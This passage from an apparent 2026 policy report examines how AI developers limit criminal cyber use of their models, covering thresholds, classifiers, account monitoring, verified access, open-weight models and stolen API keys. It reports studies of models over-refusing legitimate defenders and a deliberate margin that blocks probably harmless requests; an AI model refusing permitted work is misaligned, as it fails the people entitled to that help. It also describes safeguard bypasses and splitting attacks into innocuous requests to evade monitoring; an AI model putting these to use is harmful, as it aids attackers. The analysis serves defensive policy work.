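| High | Remove bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Tighter security around the model, safeguards against misuse before release, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
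| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from only a broad goal | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security controls |

The High threshold closely resembles Google DeepMind's bottleneck analysis. The Critical threshold concerns attacks that few criminals attempt.

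OpenAI's models have now crossed both thresholds. The company began treating its released models as High in February 2026. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. In tests led by experts, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. Irregular was more cautious after its own tests, in which Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The conclusions may differ because of which systems were counted as hardened, a term that both thresholds use in some form.

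*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. When Astra crossed the Critical threshold, OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release and strengthened its safeguards. This evidently took several weeks, and OpenAI itself decided when the safeguards were sufficient. It published the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks, on 3 September. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was also rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the thresholds.

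The other two companies had different policies in 2025, though developers revise these policies often. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set a threshold for models that could cut the overall cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. Rodriguez and colleagues write that the company responds to a dangerous capability by improving its safeguards and then making a written case that they are strong enough for the risk. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy listed cyber operations as an ability to keep investigating but set no formal threshold, so no particular test result automatically triggered stronger protections.

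### Would many medium-sized crimes count?

OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If a model enabled 10,000 additional ransomware attacks in a year and each cost the victim $500,000, the total would be $5 billion, about six times what Chainalysis estimated all ransomware groups earned in 2025. At $500,000 per attack, it would take 200,000 additional attacks to reach even $100 billion.

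The definition doesn't specify whether losses from thousands of separate crimes should be added together, or over what period. The description of the High threshold suggests that they should be added, because it lists a greater volume of existing attacks among the dangers. But OpenAI also chose its risk categories partly because the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. A steady rise in extortion of dentists and schools doesn't fit that criterion well, since police, insurers and security companies would have time to respond.

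The capability tests could also miss a model that can automate attacks on poorly protected victims but can't beat a well-protected target. Ransomware affiliates often choose victims whose devices are unpatched or whose passwords have been stolen. Google DeepMind's tenfold test could miss such a model too. In the 40-hour example, an agent that cut the pair's work to ten hours per victim would quadruple their attacks, but it would have to cut the work to four hours to meet the test. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, came closer to covering this case because it had a threshold for models that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly protected organisations.

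In practice, the gap is smaller for the strongest models. Once OpenAI treats a model as High, the safeguards against misuse also apply to people planning ordinary crimes, and the company says its protections cover many harms below the "severe" level. Weaker models are the bigger concern, because a model can be useful for ordinary crimes long before it can find unknown flaws in a browser. The extortionists in Anthropic's 2026 cases did not use its strongest models, and small open-weight models were enough for the German phishing trial.

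Murray and colleagues propose that regulators define thresholds by expected harm instead, which would count 10,000 medium-sized crimes and one catastrophe of the same total cost equally. But expected harm is hard to measure. If a regulator set the limit at a doubling of ransomware losses, the model in the first example would exceed it, because it multiplies losses by 2.6. But if each multiplier could be 20 per cent too high or too low, the true increase could be as small as 5 per cent, and the developer and the regulator could reasonably disagree about whether the model exceeds the limit. A capability threshold is easier to check but may not measure the harm that matters.

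## How do developers restrict such help?

Developers restrict criminal use of their models with written rules, training that teaches models to refuse harmful requests, separate systems that screen requests, and monitoring that can lead to a ban. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also began to reserve their models' strongest hacking abilities for customers whose identity and work they had checked. These measures probably make the strongest models much harder to misuse, but they also block a lot of legitimate security work, and most of the evidence that they work comes from the companies that run them.

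### One request, several checks

Suppose the two newcomers from the ransomware example have bought access to a company's network. They ask an agent for a program that copies every contract and invoice on a shared drive to an outside server, and they don't say why. A firm changing its storage provider could make exactly the same request.

Developers' usage policies set out what customers may do. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans ransomware, phishing, extortion, unauthorised access to computers and tools for managing botnets, but it allows security work on systems that the user owns or has permission to test. Whether a request breaks the rules can therefore depend on who owns the system, which the request may not reveal. A policy gives the company grounds to act once someone notices a violation, but it can't prevent violations by itself.

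Developers use refusal training to teach a model to decline harmful requests and answer legitimate ones. The model can base its response on the whole conversation and on anything it finds while working, such as a ransom note in the same folder. But it cannot verify who the user is, and it usually has little information about what the same person asked in other conversations.

A safeguard classifier checks the material separately from the model, so it can still block help that a user has persuaded the model to give. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says the classifiers on its Fable models cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory. They can stop an answer before it starts or partway through. OpenAI has added classifiers that work from the model's internal activity.

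Developers monitor each account as a whole. Suppose two attackers sharing an account ask for help copying contracts out of one firm on Monday and another on Tuesday, then ask for polite but firm letters to both. Each request looks ordinary, but together they are hard to explain as legitimate work. Anthropic keeps all traffic to its most capable class of models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). OpenAI has given its systems for monitoring high-risk users more context from those users' other conversations, and its Astra model refuses a wider range of requests from them.

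If investigators conclude that the pair are criminals, the company can warn them, slow their access, or suspend or close their account. If banned, the pair could open another account. Anthropic's policy forbids this, but the company can enforce the rule only if it recognises them.

Sharing intelligence involves people who have information the developer lacks. The victim knows whether a ransom demand arrived, the police may know who received the money, and another developer may have seen the rest of the operation. Anthropic reports that it shared intelligence from its 2026 cases with authorities and industry partners where appropriate.

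### Why watch the whole account?

A campaign split into small tasks may never contain a request that deserves a refusal. Suppose 1 account in 10,000 belongs to an extortionist, and extortionists are three times as likely as other customers to ask for a certain kind of help, such as finding a company's finance files. One such request raises the chance that the account belongs to an extortionist from 0.01 to 0.03 per cent, which is far too low to justify a block. Ten different requests, each three times as common among extortionists, multiply the odds by 3^10, or about 59,000, and raise the chance to about 86 per cent.

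That calculation treats the ten requests as independent evidence, which they aren't, because a system administrator who makes one of them will probably make several others. If the ten together are only as informative as five independent requests, the chance falls to 2.4 per cent. Account monitoring is therefore much better than checking single requests, but it still doesn't reliably separate attackers from people whose work resembles an attack.

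Monitoring accounts for misuse also depends on each account belonging to the person using it. One of the attackers Anthropic linked to ShinyHunters used a victim's stolen AI access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The account's earlier history would have been an honest customer's, although a sudden change in its use could have been a clue. If an attacker divides the work between several companies' models, each company sees only part of the pattern.

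### Ransomware and control servers as test cases

Anthropic and OpenAI differ more in how they write their rules than in what they forbid. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban "malicious or abusive cyber activity", fraud, scams and attempts to get round safeguards, but don't mention ransomware or botnets. Its separate Cyber Abuse Policy is more detailed. It bans malware, credential theft, data theft and denial-of-service attacks, but allows malware analysis and authorised testing that don't enable real harm. This policy appears in English in the Telugu version of OpenAI's application form for security professionals.

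| Request | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware to use on a victim | Banned by name | Banned as malware |
| A server for controlling hijacked devices | Banned by name, as a tool for managing botnets | Banned as malicious cyber activity |
| A working attack on a known flaw, for an authorised test | Blocked by default on the stronger models, but open to verified testers | Blocked by default, but open to verified testers |
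| Help with finding and updating vulnerable software | Allowed | Allowed |

The rules for verified testers are less clear. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* listed ransomware code and mass data theft as "prohibited" because people almost always use them maliciously. Approval as a tester lifted the blocks on "high risk dual use" work, such as exploiting flaws and building offensive tools, but not on prohibited work. An approval letter that Anthropic sent to a customer in September (Anthropic, 2026) also listed command-and-control infrastructure as prohibited.

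Anthropic rewrote the scheme in October. Its *Cyber Verification Program* now lists extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data as banned for everyone, but the list doesn't mention ransomware code or control servers. Approved testers may also imitate real attackers, which often requires a control channel. The general policy still bans ransomware and botnet tools, except for authorised testing. For approved testers, Anthropic seems to have switched from restricting kinds of tools to restricting the purposes they are used for, which is sensible but harder for a classifier to enforce. Even the older rule may have let some banned requests through. Helton, a security practitioner, describes his own approval in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* and calls the controls "more of a suggestion" against writing ransomware, though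 this is one person's experience.

Google also puts its most cyber-capable configuration behind a separate access tier, according to *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the analyst firm Futurum. In FAR.AI's tests, Google let every cyber request reach Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Google apparently relied more on refusal training for that model than Anthropic did for Fable 5.

### Why most flags are wrong

Criminal requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier flags mostly innocent ones. Suppose a developer receives a million requests, 100 of them malicious, and its classifier catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the rest. It would flag 95 malicious requests and about 5,000 innocent ones.

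| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 95 | 5 |
| Legitimate | about 5,000 | about 994,900 |

Only 95 of roughly 5,095 flags, or about 2 per cent, are correct.

Blocking these requests may still be reasonable, since most of the 5,000 innocent users would lose a minute rewording a question. Closing an account over one flag would be unreasonable, because an honest customer who sends 200 requests has a 63 per cent chance of at least one wrong flag. Anthropic accordingly tells users in its policy that a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

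Human review is more accurate but expensive. At five minutes each, the 5,095 flags would take about 425 hours. Developers can reduce this workload with a second automated check. If it kept 90 per cent of the correct flags and only 2 per cent of the wrong ones, reviewers would have about 186 cases, nearly half of them correct, which would take under 16 hours. In practice reviewers would save less time, because two systems trained on similar examples tend to make similar mistakes.

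Review is also too slow to stop an attack like the three-hour takeover of a company's cloud systems that Anthropic reported in 2026. A reviewer who opened that case the next morning could close the account and warn the victim but could not prevent the theft. Developers therefore need to block the most dangerous requests automatically, and can leave decisions about people and accounts to reviewers.

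Developers must weigh blocking legitimate requests against letting harmful ones through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", in which the company deliberately blocks some requests it considers probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Suppose a stricter setting in the example caught 99 malicious requests instead of 95, but wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the legitimate ones. It would stop four more malicious requests and about 15,000 more legitimate ones.

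Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model. At launch, it reported that the safeguards, which also cover biology and attempts to copy the model, affected fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. That could still mean almost 50,000 in every million sessions, and nearly all of the affected users would be innocent if criminals are as rare as in the example.

### What refusals cost defenders

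Many of the legitimate requests that models refuse come from security staff, because their work involves discussing attacks. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, March 2026) measured how often models refused students at the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition in the United States, where teams protect live systems from professional attackers. Every request was therefore legitimate. The models refused in 12.2 per cent of 2,390 conversations. The rate was 19.5 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2 per cent for GPT-4o and 6.6 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B.

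The models refused 30.5 per cent of requests that contained terms such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 per cent of other requests. They refused 43.8 per cent of requests for help with making a system harder to attack, 34.3 per cent of those about analysing malware and none about reading logs.

Models also refused the students more often when they said that they were defenders or that the work was authorised. The refusal rate for these requests was 21.8 per cent, compared with 11.6 per cent for the others. The requests might simply have been riskier, so the researchers resubmitted them without the explanations, and the rate dropped to 13.7 per cent. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate claims of authorisation with attackers, who often make false ones.

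However, suspicious words explain only a small part of the problem. The published rates imply that only about 120 conversations contained such terms, and that these account for fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals. The study's most striking result, a 50 per cent refusal rate for requests with both a suspicious term and a claim of authorisation, appears to come from about ten conversations. The researchers' own analysis also found that the listed terms and claims of authorisation predicted refusals poorly, while a measure of the request's overall meaning predicted them fairly well.

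The researchers also defined refusal broadly, counting vague answers and advice to consult a professional. The models date from 2024, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current services. But the problem has persisted. In the 2026 test by Saebo and colleagues, several leading models refused more than a quarter of safe security tasks.

Anyone can type a claim of authorisation, so these claims are unreliable. But a model that ignores them all can't treat a hospital's security team differently from a thief who asks the same question.

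### Verified access

Developers have tried to solve this by checking people's identity outside the conversation. OpenAI began with a pilot in February 2026, described in its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Two months later it planned to extend the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). The article described a shift from restricting what models do to verifying who uses them. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak. Anthropic's equivalent has had three levels since October.

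| Level | Intended work | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Most defensive work, with general models | Individuals and organisations |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Authorised testing and research on attacks, with specialised models | Individuals and organisations |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations |
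| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Authorised attacks and the tools for them | Organisations, with up to 75 users |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations, with up to 25 users |

Anthropic asks individual applicants for a passport or similar document and sometimes a live photograph. A small testing firm that wants Red Team Access generally must have been in business for at least a year, employ two certified testers and show evidence of recent work. The US government helps review every application for the highest level.

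Approved users can get much more help from a developer's models than other users can. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of a set of advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for approved specialists, completed 95 per cent.

Daybreak Blue removes the screening around the model but raised Sol's rate only to 2 per cent, so the model's training caused nearly all the refusals of these requests. Saebo and colleagues found that filters and switching produced almost all refusals by closed models. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because a filter that acts first also blocks requests that the model might have refused anyway. The two tests used different requests, so they don't show how often the different safeguards would block the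 same request.

Criminals would have a strong reason to steal a verified account, because its safeguards are reduced. OpenAI has required individual members to use physical security keys since September. Access keys in Anthropic's programme expire after at most seven days, which would have interrupted the three-week misuse of the stolen key. Both companies still monitor approved users. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that the checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

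These programmes also give the companies influence over the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI developers now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. A legitimate new firm may fail the tests just because it is new.

### Restricted release and rerouting

When Anthropic finished Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it withheld the model from the public and offered it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, so that defenders could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (Nolan, 2026) reported that these organisations would use the model to prepare their defences. The project began with about 50 participants, and in June Anthropic added 150 more, including power, water and healthcare organisations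 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026).

On 9 June Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. It gave Glasswing participants Claude Mythos 5, which has its cyber safeguards lifted, and made Claude Fable 5 available to everyone. When a classifier detects a risky cyber request to Fable 5, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. If the pair in the example asked Fable 5 to build malware, their request would go to Opus 4.8, which has its own safeguards and might refuse.

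Rerouting requests to a weaker model inconveniences innocent users less than refusing them, because most still get a useful answer. It also limits the help available to criminals, since those who get past every remaining safeguard reach only the weaker model. But that model may still give them enough help. Opus models were among those that criminals used in the extortion cases Anthropic reported in 2026.

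OpenAI adopted a similar arrangement for Astra in September. It released the model to the public with safeguards and gave a small group of testers access to its full cyber abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the companies.

Three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government restricted foreigners' access to both new Anthropic models. It had learned that Amazon researchers could get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to demonstrate an attack. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

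Anthropic then tested other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could also produce the demonstration. If these results are right, the bypass gave attackers almost no extra help. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. The government lifted its restrictions on 30 June. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI was also asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

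The episode showed that there was no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is. Anthropic has since proposed a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must do to use it, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon finding would score very low on the first measure.

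### How good is the evidence?

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models in the operations it investigated between December 2025 and August 2026. But Fable 5 was open to the public for only about nine weeks of that period, and Mythos was never generally available. Also, if a criminal's request to Fable 5 was rerouted to Opus 4.8, any misuse might appear in the records under Opus.

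Anthropic can also count only the misuse it detects. If five criminal groups had misused Fable 5 and the company had a 30 per cent chance of noticing each, there would be a 17 per cent chance that it noticed none. Finding no cases is consistent with strong safeguards, but also with a few undetected cases, or with criminals who were satisfied with cheaper models.

SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI's safeguards had blocked direct malicious requests in every case in the company's October 2025 report. The OpenAI report also described users trying to refine malware components or develop control systems, presumably through less openly malicious requests, so the blocked requests are only limited evidence that the safeguards prevent such help.

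Laboratory tests measure more directly how well a model resists misuse. OpenAI reports that, in tests of attempts to get round cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company designed such requests to defeat earlier models, so the comparison favours the newer one. To check that Astra had not just learned its training examples, OpenAI took half the requests from an attacking system that it had not used in training. The tests also exclude classifiers and monitoring, so they probably understate how hard the full service is to misuse.

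Outsiders have also tested the full protections. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic offered rewards for a universal bypass, meaning one that works across a wide range of harmful tasks. Testers found none in more than 1,000 hours. However, AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, later examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic. OpenAI has given both institutes GPT-5.4-Cyber to test its abilities and safeguards.

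Given this outside evidence and FAR.AI's results, the safeguards on the strongest models probably stop most straightforward attempts. The evidence is weaker on whether they stop patient criminals who divide their work into ordinary requests. The developers still decide what counts as misuse, investigate it and choose which cases to publish. They have a commercial interest in appearing safe, though Anthropic has published detailed, embarrassing accounts of extortion carried out with its own products.

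Outsiders could test account monitoring better by running simulated campaigns against practice networks through ordinary accounts, splitting the work as a criminal might. They would record how many campaigns the developer stopped, at what stage and after how many hours. If the developer stopped about 80 per cent of campaigns, a test of roughly 60 would measure that share to within 10 percentage points. The testers would need the companies' cooperation, because OpenAI's policy bans "unsolicited safety testing" and Anthropic's forbids deliberate attempts to bypass its safeguards without permission.

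## What lies beyond a developer's reach?

A developer can refuse, screen or ban only the people who use its own service, and to do so it often has to know who they are. Criminals can avoid these controls by running an open-weight model themselves, using access stolen from a paying customer, or buying a chatbot made for crime. Open-weight models matter most, because the best of them are only about four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking. Defenders, banks and police can still disrupt the parts of an attack that happen outside the model, especially the payment. Criminal law covers the attackers, but the main laws on AI developers deal with very large harms, so much ordinary cybercrime falls outside them.

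### How far behind are open-weight models?

AISI gives open and closed models the same tasks, then checks how much earlier a closed model with similar results came out. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported in July 2026 that the gap had narrowed to between four and seven months, from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the Chinese model's cyber abilities were level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the research group Epoch AI found a slightly longer gap for the next version, GLM-5.3.

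In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI had matched a model that Anthropic offers only to selected organisations.

| Open-weight model | Tester and test | Closed model with similar results | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | AISI, 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
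| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | AISI, 32-step attack on a simulated company | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Epoch AI, index of cyber benchmarks | The best closed models of 6–7 months earlier | 6–7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | AISI, new simulated networks | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4 months |

Kimi completed the attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten, according to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026). A test this small could easily have missed a large difference between the models. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber safeguards switched off, did so in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

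The gap also depends on the model and the test. In a joint British and American assessment in July, Kimi's previous version scored 32.2 per cent overall, while leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). GLM-5.3, by contrast, scored 84.5 per cent on a benchmark for finding known flaws, beating Anthropic's Fable 5 (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). It looked weaker on longer work. Irregular found that it completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, though this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

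Open-weight models may therefore be closer to the leading models on individual tasks than on whole attacks. AISI saw the same pattern with GLM-5.2, but it ran fewer long tests and could not tell whether the model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not keep track of a long plan.

### How long does a restriction protect anyone?

Even perfect safeguards on a closed model would keep an ability from criminals only until an open-weight model had it too. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 and seven months after it announced Mythos Preview. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

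Those months are useful if defenders repair their systems in the meantime. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic study by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that participants in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. But a flaw stays open until someone writes a fix and users install it.

If half of the systems still missing a fix install it every two months, about 9 per cent would remain exposed after seven months and 25 per cent after four. If finding the flaws and writing the fixes takes the first three months, those figures would rise to 25 and 71 per cent. In both cases, a head start of four months instead of seven would leave nearly three times as many systems open to attack.

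Most of this protection has already gone for ordinary extortion. In RAND's follow-up study, an agent running on Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models solved every challenge. CAISI's comparison suggests that a downloadable model had similar cyber abilities by June 2026, so a novice could probably get much the same help with no developer watching. The extortionists that Anthropic caught in 2026 were not using its strongest models.

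*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argues that restricting closed models can no longer keep powerful hacking abilities from attackers. This is right about the abilities open-weight models already have, but too strong as a general claim. In December, Kimi K3.1 Pro still could not complete AISI's hardest network, and defenders gain time each month that no open-weight model can.

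### What can the developer of an open-weight model do?

Most of what such a developer can do has to happen before release. Axios reported that Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and gave selected security partners earlier access in a controlled setting. The reporters Baptista and Chen wrote that Z.ai also trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and built systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. Screening and monitoring protect only the copies that Z.ai runs. Someone who downloads the model can leave them out, and can often undo the refusal training.

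Few people may need to remove a model's safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks in a test by the research organisation SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks in AISI's test. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, and has an interest in that comparison, but the two independent tests also suggest that other models have weak safeguards.

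Open-weight models are also cheap. A long run on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. The largest models need costly hardware, so many users will rent it or pay a company to run the model. Those companies could set rules and watch for abuse, but a criminal who finds one too strict can switch to another.

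In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, and that privately run agents could change it by helping with many tasks at once. This fits the evidence on ransomware, where agents have scanned, moved between machines and sorted data. It fits less well where a criminal business depends on accounts and accomplices, because a privately run model does not supply either.

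### Stolen access

Criminals who want a closed model can use somebody else's account. A business usually connects its software to a model with a key, which works like a long password, and pays for all use of that key. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that several criminal groups now do little besides steal AI access. They find some keys in apps and websites where customers have exposed them by accident, and take others from hacked machines. Brokers buy the keys and often supply resellers, who offer access to models and replace each key once it stops working.

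Some resellers cheat their customers too. A group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers offered discounted access to Claude but secretly sent the customers' questions to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' real Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers.

A stolen API key hides the attacker because the developer's records show the name of the customer it was stolen from, who may have passed an identity check. Blocking the key also cuts off that customer's software. One political hacker ran a month-long campaign against European parties, media and think tanks entirely on stolen keys.

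The customer whose key is stolen also pays for the criminal's use of the model. Fifty runs at AISI's price of $85 each would cost the customer $4,250, possibly before anyone noticed. Avoiding that bill matters little to a gang demanding $75,000 or more, which would probably value the disguise more, but it matters more in low-value crime. If an attempt needs $2 of model use and brings in $1.50 on average, a criminal who pays for the model loses an average of 50 cents per attempt, while one with a stolen key makes $1.50.

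A developer still has some control over stolen access, because the requests pass through its systems. Classifiers can block a request for malware no matter whose key is used, so stolen access is most useful for requests that look like ordinary work. Access to unreleased models has been harder to steal. Anthropic describes a criminal who wanted an unreleased Claude model and attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The criminal tried more than a dozen approaches but never got the model.

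### Chatbots sold to criminals

Sellers on criminal forums advertise chatbots with no rules. The best known is WormGPT, which first appeared in July 2023. Its maker reportedly built it on GPT-J, a small open-weight model, and claimed to have trained it further on malware. The maker soon shut it down because of the publicity, but others have since reused the name. In late 2025 Unit 42 examined one of these successors, WormGPT 4, and a free rival called KawaiiGPT.

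| | WormGPT 4 | KawaiiGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $50 a month, $175 a year or $220 for life | Free |
| Advertised as | AI "without boundaries" | A custom-built model |
| Underlying model | The makers won't say | Unknown |
| Audience | 571 subscribers to its Telegram channel | More than 500 registered users, by its own count |
| What Unit 42 obtained | A basic program for locking files, and a ransom note | A phishing email, a ransom note and simple scripts |

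Neither seller has shown that it has its own model. WormGPT 4's makers will neither confirm nor deny that they use an existing model and bypass its safeguards. KawaiiGPT's creator mentioned Grok and Claude in a progress update, which may mean the product relied partly on commercial models.

WormGPT 4's price also suggests that it is a chatbot that's cheap to run, or that it depends on access the seller doesn't pay for. At GLM-5.2's advertised rates, five long agent runs would cost more than a lifetime subscription, so the seller would lose money on anyone who used a model of that standard heavily.

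Unit 42 calls the locking program functional but rudimentary, and says KawaiiGPT's script for moving between machines contained nothing very new. It still concludes that KawaiiGPT lets novices deploy a complete ransomware operation and concentrate on breaking in. But breaking in and taking over the network are most of the difficulty, and criminals could already rent better ransomware. Unit 42 tested single requests rather than attacks, and its parent company sells security products.

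These chatbots probably add little for anyone who can run a recent open-weight model. Their main appeal is convenience. A beginner pays about half the average price of illicit access to one company's network and gets a website, a chat channel and other users to ask for help.

### Who else can interfere?

Even with a perfect plan and a tireless agent, an attacker needs things that other people control.

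| What the attacker needs | Who can get in the way | What a capable model changes |
|---|---|---|
| A way in | Software makers and network owners, by fixing flaws and protecting logins | Shortens the time they have to act |
| Servers and web addresses | Hosting firms, domain registrars and police | Makes lost ones quick to replace |
| Time inside the network | Security staff who notice the intrusion | Speeds up the attack, though it may also make more noise |
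| A victim under pressure | The victim, by keeping backups that the attacker can't reach | Little, except that theft of data still gives the attacker a threat |
| Usable money | Banks, payment services and cryptocurrency exchanges | Very little |

Patching remains the best defence against common attacks, because many of them use old flaws, but it has become less dependable against new flaws. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit the "patch gap", the time between a software maker publishing a fix and users receiving it. With $1,000 of computing, the model worked out the flaws behind published fixes for the Firefox browser and built attacks that could read a visitor's files and steal saved passwords. It succeeded against six recent releases. Updating promptly would not have protected users, because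 the update had not yet reached them. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, would have to shorten the gap.

People also have to do the repairs. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) cites a report that the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain after a run of serious flaws in October 2026. Lambert took this as a sign that the system was working, which is reasonable while the specialists are keeping up, though a longer run of such months would be a better test.

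Agents weaken some of these outside controls much more than others. Suppose police or a hosting firm shut down a gang's server every 30 days. The gang loses 17 per cent of its working time if it needs five days to rebuild the server, but only about 0.4 per cent if an agent rebuilds it in three hours. If exchanges freeze half of the gang's ransom payments, however, it loses half its income no matter how fast the agent rebuilds the server.

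Anthropic's cases support this emphasis on money. The company reports that people still turn the stolen data into cash, and that agents have lowered the cost of attacks while leaving the possible rewards largely unchanged. Cheaper attacks make poorer victims worth attacking, so banks and exchanges may have to trace more small payments. Arrests also remain useful, because a gang can replace a server far more easily than the person who launders its money.

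### Criminal liability

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 apply whether a person types the commands or directs an agent to do so. The US act covers unauthorised access to computers, deliberate damage, and threats to damage systems or disclose stolen data. It also covers fraudulent trade in passwords and similar access information, which should include most sales of stolen AI keys. The British act bans unauthorised access to computers and unauthorised interference with them.

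Asking a chatbot how ransomware gangs work is not normally a crime. But if the two newcomers in the earlier example agreed to extort a company and took steps to do it, they could be guilty of conspiracy even if no attack succeeded.

Sellers of criminal chatbots can also be liable. The British Act makes it an offence to supply a program or data while believing that someone is likely to use it to commit a computer crime. A seller who advertises help with ransomware would struggle to deny that belief. The developer of a general model could deny it much more easily, even knowing that a few of its many users will be criminals. Enforcement is difficult because police have to identify the attackers, who may live in a country that won't arrest them. When attackers use stolen access, the developer's records point to the wrong person.

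### Duties of developers

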